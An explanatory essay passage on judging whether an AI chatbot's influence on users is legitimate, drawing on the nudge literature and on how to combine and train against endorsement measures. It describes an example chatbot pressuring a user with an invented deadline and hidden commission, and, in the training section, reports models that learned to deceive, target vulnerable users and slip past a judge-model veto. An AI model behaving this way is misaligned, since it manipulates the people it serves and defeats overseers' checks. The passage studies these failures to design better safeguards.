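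Researchers therefore need evidence that the influence couldn't have affected. For example, they can compare Nadia with similar people randomly assigned not to use the chatbot, which shows how her views might have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues point out that such comparisons conceal value judgements. For recommender systems, for instance, "without it" might mean using a competitor's system or no platform at all, and the changes people would have gone through anyway aren't necessarily good.

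Another source is Nadia's own view before she started using the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask people how much time they would want to spend on it next month, and ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. If Nadia said at the start that she would welcome relying on a chatbot for big decisions, and she still does, the chatbot can't have produced her earlier answer. If she would have been horrified then and is delighted now, thorough manipulation is one explanation. But someone who once dreaded university and now loves philosophy might give the same pair of answers, and we would normally attribute that change to education, not manipulation.

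## Which measure should prevail when they conflict?

Someone who once dreaded university and now loves philosophy has given two sincere answers, and no further survey can establish which should count, because that is partly a question of value. Economists and philosophers have debated a similar question about nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. Most of their arguments also apply to AI influence.

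### The person's informed later judgement

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in their 2008 book *Nudge* that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) says that welfare is what ultimately matters, and that people's own judgements are a good but imperfect test of it. One of his examples is Edna, a professor who thinks she should join her university's pension plan but never gets round to it. When the university starts enrolling staff automatically, she is very glad. Anyone who objected on her behalf would have to explain what they knew about her interests that she didn't.

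For AI influence, this position favours the debrief rating and delayed reflection, as long as the person knows the facts. But some people would approve whichever way they were steered. Sunstein describes Mary, who prefers a cheap health plan with limited cover if that is the default, but an expensive, comprehensive plan if that is the default. Because she would approve of either default, her approval can't be used to choose between them.

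Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives a harder case. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus that will very probably cause any child she conceives now to develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the child she conceives will not face this risk. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait. Her later judgement would be sincere and fully informed, but it is a bad reason to conceive now.

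Sunstein replies that the standard still rules out some nudges. If a cafeteria moves the salads to the front and a customer dislikes the salad she gets, the nudge has failed. Where people would accept several outcomes, he suggests studying their welfare directly or finding out what informed people choose when they have to decide for themselves. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) adds that regulators should presume in favour of people's choices about their own lives only if those choices are informed and sufficiently free from bias. Even then, evidence about welfare can override them.

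This reply gives outsiders a large role, because somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. Pettigrew's example is a nudge that raises a worker's pension contributions from £140 to £200 a month. Suppose she cares much less about her retired self than her present one. A version of her who made no reasoning mistakes would welcome the nudge if that preference is a mistake, but might not if it is simply what she values. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, doubts that any such corrected version of a person exists, since behavioural economics has found that people have no stable ranking of their options.

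*Constructive Alignment* deals with the problem by making later endorsement one of five requirements. Another limits how far an AI system may shift someone's preferences, in simplified form:

Σ d(preferences at time t with the system, preferences at time t under a baseline) ≤ B

Here d is the distance between the two sets of preferences, and B is the limit on the system's total influence. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. A chatbot that slowly taught Nadia to rely on it for everything could exceed the limit even if she was delighted. But the limit applies to the amount of change, so only the choice of baseline can distinguish a good teacher from a flatterer.

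### The truth, where there is one

The best argument for letting facts prevail is that people can approve of something because they are mistaken about it. If Nadia had missed the £250 charge, she might have approved of the account because she thought withdrawals were free. Correcting her wouldn't impose anyone else's values on her, because she herself wants to be right about the charge.

But people sometimes welcome a false belief. Suppose a runner asks a chatbot to exaggerate her chances of finishing a marathon in under four hours, because she trains harder when she is overconfident. She believes the exaggeration, finishes in four hours and ten minutes, her best time, and is delighted with the chatbot's influence. An accuracy check would count against that influence because it gave her a false belief.

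If a person had already agreed that a chatbot might mislead her, someone who gives priority to truth can treat the chatbot's right to do so as a separate question that she had settled. This seems right, but it narrows the position, because a false belief then counts decisively against the influence only if the person hadn't agreed to risk having one.

Researchers can be wrong even on factual questions. Jones and Bergen warn that people dispute many claims or change their minds about them over time, and that researchers' own view of what is true is provisional and likely to reflect their biases. *Constructive Alignment* also requires that a system not be expected to increase the factual errors behind a person's preferences. This requirement excludes moral disagreements, and the paper advises caution where reliable evidence is scarce.

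### Outside judgement and fair procedures

If a chatbot has changed the standards by which Nadia judges it, asking her again may only show how well it changed them. Waiting may not help. In the small study by Asif and colleagues, people who had three or more manipulative interactions returned to their earlier behaviour 28% more slowly, although that figure comes from the researchers' model of how influence fades. One alternative is to ask people the chatbot hasn't influenced, or to use a fair procedure such as the deliberative polls behind *DeliberationBench*.

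Another such procedure is to compare Nadia with similar people. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) is about how economists should judge welfare when people choose inconsistently. For people whose own choices are an unreliable guide to their welfare, such as those with dementia, it suggests substituting the choices of otherwise similar people whose decision-making is sound. For Nadia, researchers could find savers with similar incomes and ageing roofs, give them the same facts without the compliments or the deadline, and see which account they choose.

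Outsiders may mistake an unpopular conclusion for a manipulated one. Suppose Ruth discusses her religious doubts with a chatbot for months, hears good arguments on both sides, and leaves the strict faith she grew up in. Her family thinks the chatbot manipulated her. Similar people who have never used a chatbot nearly always stay in the faith. Her family's judgment and the comparison with non-users would both count against a change she has thought about carefully.

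A defender of outside judgement should reply that outsiders may overrule Ruth only if they have evidence that something impaired her judgement. For Bernheim and Rangel, such evidence might include forgetting a crucial fact or failing a simple test of knowledge. Her family's dislike of her conclusion doesn't count. This reply protects Ruth, but it also makes outside judgement a fallback for when there are specific grounds to distrust the person's own.

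### What the person wanted beforehand

People also have views about how they want to change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. Meta-preferences are preferences about one's own preferences, as when someone wishes he didn't have sexist instincts. Preference-change preferences are about how preferences form. Franklin and colleagues argue that a person can end up with preferences she wanted and still have reason to object to how she got them.

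If Nadia writes these views down before she uses the chatbot, the chatbot can't have influenced them. She might write that she is willing to change her mind in response to facts, but doesn't want to be rushed and wants to know who earns a commission. That would settle her objection to the Friday deadline on the first evening, without waiting ten months to see whether the roof leaks.

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) propose that a system ask for consent before recommending something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance. But they point out that a system could first change what the user wants to become, and then get her consent to other changes. The views Nadia recorded before her first conversation are therefore better evidence than consent she gives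 in her hundredth.

Earlier preferences can also be worse than later ones. Jonathan, one of Sunstein's characters, enjoys making phone calls while driving. Vivid warnings persuade him to stop, and he now can't imagine why anyone would do it. If his earlier preference prevailed, the warnings would have wronged him. The best reply is to ask people about methods rather than results. Jonathan might not have wanted to give up his calls, but he could have agreed that true warnings about danger are a fair way to change his mind. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one.

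Bernheim and Rangel have a deeper objection to letting people settle their own conflicts in advance. Suppose Nadia decides one calm Sunday that her calm decisions should outrank those she makes late in the evening. That decision is itself a calm one, so it isn't neutral between the two. She could then decide how much Sunday's decision should count, but she would need another decision to justify that one, and so on without end. Giving priority to her earlier views is therefore a value judgement, though it may be a sensible one.

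A compromise is to require approval both before and after. Pettigrew shows that this can fail too. In his example, someone who is deciding whether to adopt a child values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, those values will fall to 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, yet adopting makes his life much worse by his own lights. Pettigrew's remedy is to add up the values of his present and future selves:

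value of an outcome = w × value to present self + (1 − w) × value to future self

If w is 3/4, parenthood is worth 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99. Life without children is worth 120, because his values don't change if he doesn't adopt. A nudge towards adoption would therefore fail the test.

However, the remedy can justify nudges that seem illegitimate. Pettigrew also considers someone who now values parenthood at 8 and life without children at 12, but will value parenthood at 128 once she adopts. He first says that a government nudge into parenthood seems illegitimate here, but ends up accepting it because his formula gives parenthood a value of 38 against 12. With these numbers, the nudge would pass if the future self had any weight above 1/30. A chatbot that made its users adore depending on it could pass just as easily, because the formula gives most influence to whichever self feels most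 strongly.

### Ranking only where the judgements agree

Bernheim and Rangel's own approach is to leave some conflicts unresolved. They start from all the choices a person makes between the same options in different conditions, such as at different times or with different defaults. They then discard choices in which she misperceived her options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, but nobody concludes that they want a car to hit them. With the remaining choices, economists may rank one option above another only if

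x P* y: she never chooses y when x is available

If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, there is no ranking.

Their theory covers one person's choices, but researchers could extend it to the four measures by discarding judgements that rest on a known error and drawing a conclusion only where the rest agree. In Nadia's case, they would discard the readers' verdict because the readers didn't know about the commission. Her debrief rating and the accuracy check are unfavourable but her delayed reflection is favourable, so they would draw no conclusion.

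Researchers can resolve part of that apparent stalemate by separating the process from the result. At ten months, Nadia said she was glad she had moved the money, but she did not say she accepted the invented deadline. So none of the remaining judgements supports the chatbot's methods, and her debrief rating counts against them. For the account itself, what she said she needed still conflicts with what she now likes, and this approach does not settle which should prevail.

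A rule that requires the measures to agree can easily become useless. *Constructive Alignment* describes a similar rule, under which a system may act only if every version of the person's preferences would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Doing nothing always passes this test, so a system that followed the rule would probably do nothing much of the time. A chatbot, for example, might never tell anyone about a better savings account.

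Bernheim and Rangel answer that people's choices are usually coherent enough to rank many options, and that economists should accept the ambiguity where they aren't. Researchers who disagree about which judgements to discard can check whether the disagreement changes the conclusion. Here, the conclusion about the chatbot's methods no longer holds if they include the verdict of the readers who didn't know about the commission. The conclusion therefore depends on excluding those readers, which is easy to defend.

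The table applies all five positions to Nadia.

| What should prevail | How the chatbot persuaded her | The account itself |
|---|---|---|
| Informed later judgement | Unacceptable, given her debrief rating | Acceptable at ten months |
| Truth | Unacceptable, because the deadline was baseless | Unsuitable, because it charges for early withdrawal |
| Outside judgement | Acceptable to the three readers, but probably not once they know about the commission | Depends on what similar, well-informed savers choose |
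| Prior preferences | Unacceptable, if she had objected in advance to pressure and hidden commissions | Unsuitable by her earlier condition about charges |
| Only what the sound judgements agree on | Unacceptable | No verdict |

Once everyone knows the facts, all five positions would probably count against the chatbot's methods. They disagree only about the account.

### Facts, values and tastes

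Which measure should prevail depends on the question. The accuracy check should prevail on whether the account charges for early withdrawal, because that is a matter of fact. How much risk Nadia should accept for an extra £150 a year is a matter of value, so her informed judgement should usually prevail, with her earlier views used to check whether the chatbot has changed her priorities. Outsiders should overrule her only with evidence that the influence has impaired her judgement.

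Other people have even less to decide in questions of taste. If a chatbot persuades someone to try a detective novel and she loves it, no expert can show that she is wrong. Her earlier preferences also matter less, since recommendations are partly meant to find books she would never have picked. Observers can still object if the chatbot lied about the other books.

Which measure should prevail also depends on the purpose. When researchers judge a single case, they can tell Nadia about the observers' objections, hear her reasons and ask her again. But her later answer also depends on luck with the roof.

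Luck matters less in a comparison between two models, because some people in each group will have bad outcomes by chance. Delayed reflection can then be a good measure, even if it is unreliable for any one conversation. But an error that favours one model doesn't average out. If one chatbot flatters people and the other doesn't, collecting more approval ratings won't remove the bias.

### Three ways of combining the measures

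Developers usually want one verdict, so they need a rule for combining the scores. They could give every measure a veto, go by the majority, or use a weighted sum. In the invented example below, each measure scores a conversation from 0 to 10, and 5 or more is favourable. The accuracy score could be based on how many of the person's requirements her choice met. A majority means at least three favourable scores out of four. In the weighted sum, the debrief rating has a weight of 0.4 and each of the others has 0.2, and a total of 5 or more is accepted.

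| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debrief rating | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Delayed reflection | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Third-party verdict | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Accuracy-based judgement | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| **Any measure may veto** | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| **Majority** | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| **Weighted sum** | Accept (7.0) | Reject (4.0) | Accept (6.8) |

The veto rejects all three conversations, even though Ana's fell only one point short on one measure. The majority rule doesn't count how strongly people object, so it accepts Ben's, although he was appalled when he learned how the chatbot had influenced him. The weighted sum does count the strength of his objection, but it also lets Cleo's enthusiasm after the debrief make up for her later doubts, and it could let a good interest rate make up for a lie.

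The rules also make different kinds of mistake. A false alarm occurs when a rule rejects influence that the person would endorse on full reflection, and a miss occurs when it accepts influence that she wouldn't. Suppose each measure, reduced to favourable or unfavourable, is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The weighted rule now accepts a conversation if the weights of the favourable measures total more than 0.5. The last column assumes that people would endorse the influence in 900 of 1,000 conversations.

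| Rule | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Mistakes in 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any measure may veto | 59% | 0.2% | 531 false alarms, fewer than 1 miss |
| Majority | 18% | 3% | 163 false alarms, 3 misses |
| Weighted sum | 10% | 10% | 94 false alarms, 10 misses |

When influence deserves approval, all four measures are favorable only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time, so the veto wrongly rejects it the other 59%. Switching from the weighted sum to the majority rule adds about 9 false alarms for each miss it prevents, and switching from the majority rule to the veto adds about 144. A developer would prefer the veto only if they considered a miss extremely harmful, which might be reasonable for medical advice but not for book recommendations.

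These figures change if the influence can distort one of the measures. If it always produces a favourable debrief rating, as a deception might if the debrief didn't correct it, the weighted sum misses 49% of unacceptable conversations, because the distorted measure has the largest weight. The majority rule misses 10%, and the veto still misses under 1%. The weights should therefore depend on both how accurate each measure normally is and how easily the influence could distort it.

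Counting votes also requires somebody to decide what counts as a separate vote, a problem Bernheim and Rangel raise about favouring whatever a person chooses most often. If the company asks Nadia every month whether she is glad she moved her money, it could have ten favourable answers to set against one bad debrief rating. The rarer judgement may also be the better one, if it is the only one she made knowing all the facts.

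A sensible compromise is to reserve the veto for specific findings, such as a confirmed lie or a broken requirement, and to combine the other scores using weights. Checkers will rarely be wrong about whether the bank set a Friday deadline, so such a veto would add few false alarms. It would also prevent high scores for a pleasant conversation from offsetting the lie.

### Why training changes the answer

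A measure that works well for comparing chatbots can fail as a training target. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as a score that correlates with the true goal under some ordinary pattern of behaviour. Average speed, for instance, is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But training to raise the score may produce behaviour for which the correlation no longer holds. In four realistic simulations, including one of training a language model on human feedback, optimising the proxy weakened the correlation and made performance on the true goal worse than before training.

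Suppose that a measure correlates at 0.6 with true endorsement, and that both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer generates 100 replies and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, the best of 100 scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The expected endorsement is

0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 standard deviations

So selection helps, but the score exaggerates the improvement. To see where the rest comes from, write the score as a mixture of endorsement E and an unrelated error ε:

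score = 0.6 × E + 0.8 × ε

Endorsement contributes 0.9 to the winning reply's score of 2.5, and error contributes 1.6, so nearly two-thirds of the score is error. The developer has mostly selected a reply that the measure overrates.

Under these assumptions, choosing from more replies would still raise endorsement. Training is more dangerous because it can change what kinds of replies the model writes. Suppose that the error comes partly from flattery, and training produces a style that raises ε by 5 and lowers E by 2. The score rises by 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8, more than it did for the best of the 100 ordinary replies, even though endorsement falls by two standard deviations.

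In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) describe an early experiment of this kind. They trained language models to please simulated users. Another model played each user and, according to their online account, rated the replies on a ten-point scale. The trained models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. An average rating would hardly reveal this. A random check of 100 users would include two vulnerable users on average, and about one check in eight would include none.

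As a remedy, the researchers tried adding a third-party verdict to the training by having another language model veto problematic conversations. They report in their summary that this didn't always work and sometimes encouraged subtler manipulation. The experiment can't show how common such behaviour is in commercial chatbots, because real users may respond differently from simulated ones. But it does show that a measure can become a target even when it is meant to catch misbehaviour. A preference model may not help either, since the one that Sharma and colleagues tested did little to filter out disempowering replies.

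For training, then, how well a measure resists the influence matters as much as how closely it normally tracks endorsement. Suppose an accuracy check correlates with endorsement at only 0.4, but the model can't affect its errors. Picking the best of 100 replies by that check would raise endorsement by about 1.0, less than the 1.5 from the other measure. The check is therefore worse for selecting among ordinary replies, but it could still be better for training, because the model can't discover a flattering style that raises the score while lowering endorsement.

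None of the measures is completely out of reach, but developers can make each one harder to influence.

| Measure | How a model could influence it | How to make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rating (not one of the four) | Flatter or reassure the person | Don't use it alone as a reward |
| Debrief rating | Create beliefs or standards that survive the debrief | Have independent researchers write the debrief from the company's records |
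| Delayed reflection | Keep talking to the person until she answers | Ask after a break from the chatbot |
| Third-party verdict | Use phrases that please readers or a judge model | Change the judges often and tell them about hidden incentives |
| Accuracy-based judgement | Lead the person to state requirements that are easy to meet | Record her requirements before the conversation |

Information about real or simulated outcomes can also make delayed judgements harder for a model to influence, as Liang and colleagues argued for hindsight ratings. But a measure that a model can't influence may still be a poor target. For example, a chatbot can't change an interest rate by flattering someone, but a model that learned only to find the highest rate would not take Nadia's roof into account.

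Combining measures helps most when a model can't exploit them all in the same way. If two measures each correlate at 0.6 with endorsement and their errors are independent, their average correlates at 0.73, and choosing the highest-scoring of 100 replies raises endorsement by about 1.8 standard deviations instead of 1.5. Averaging offers little protection against flattery if flattery raises both measures, as it might with an approval rating and a delayed reflection.

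Developers can also limit how far training changes a model. They commonly penalise a model for wording its replies very differently from an earlier version of itself. Laidlaw and colleagues had better results when they penalised changes in the situations the model brought about as well as in its actions. For example, this method would penalise a chatbot for steering conversations towards unusual emotional dependence, even if each reply looked ordinary. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train for the worst case among all the rewards that fit a known correlation, and report better worst-case results than with Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

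Both approaches depend on how strongly the proxy correlates with the true goal. For endorsement, nobody knows how strong that correlation is, and training could change it. Developers should therefore keep at least one good measure out of training, such as debrief ratings that independent researchers collect, and use it only to check the finished model. If they keep adjusting the model until it passes, they will need a new measure.
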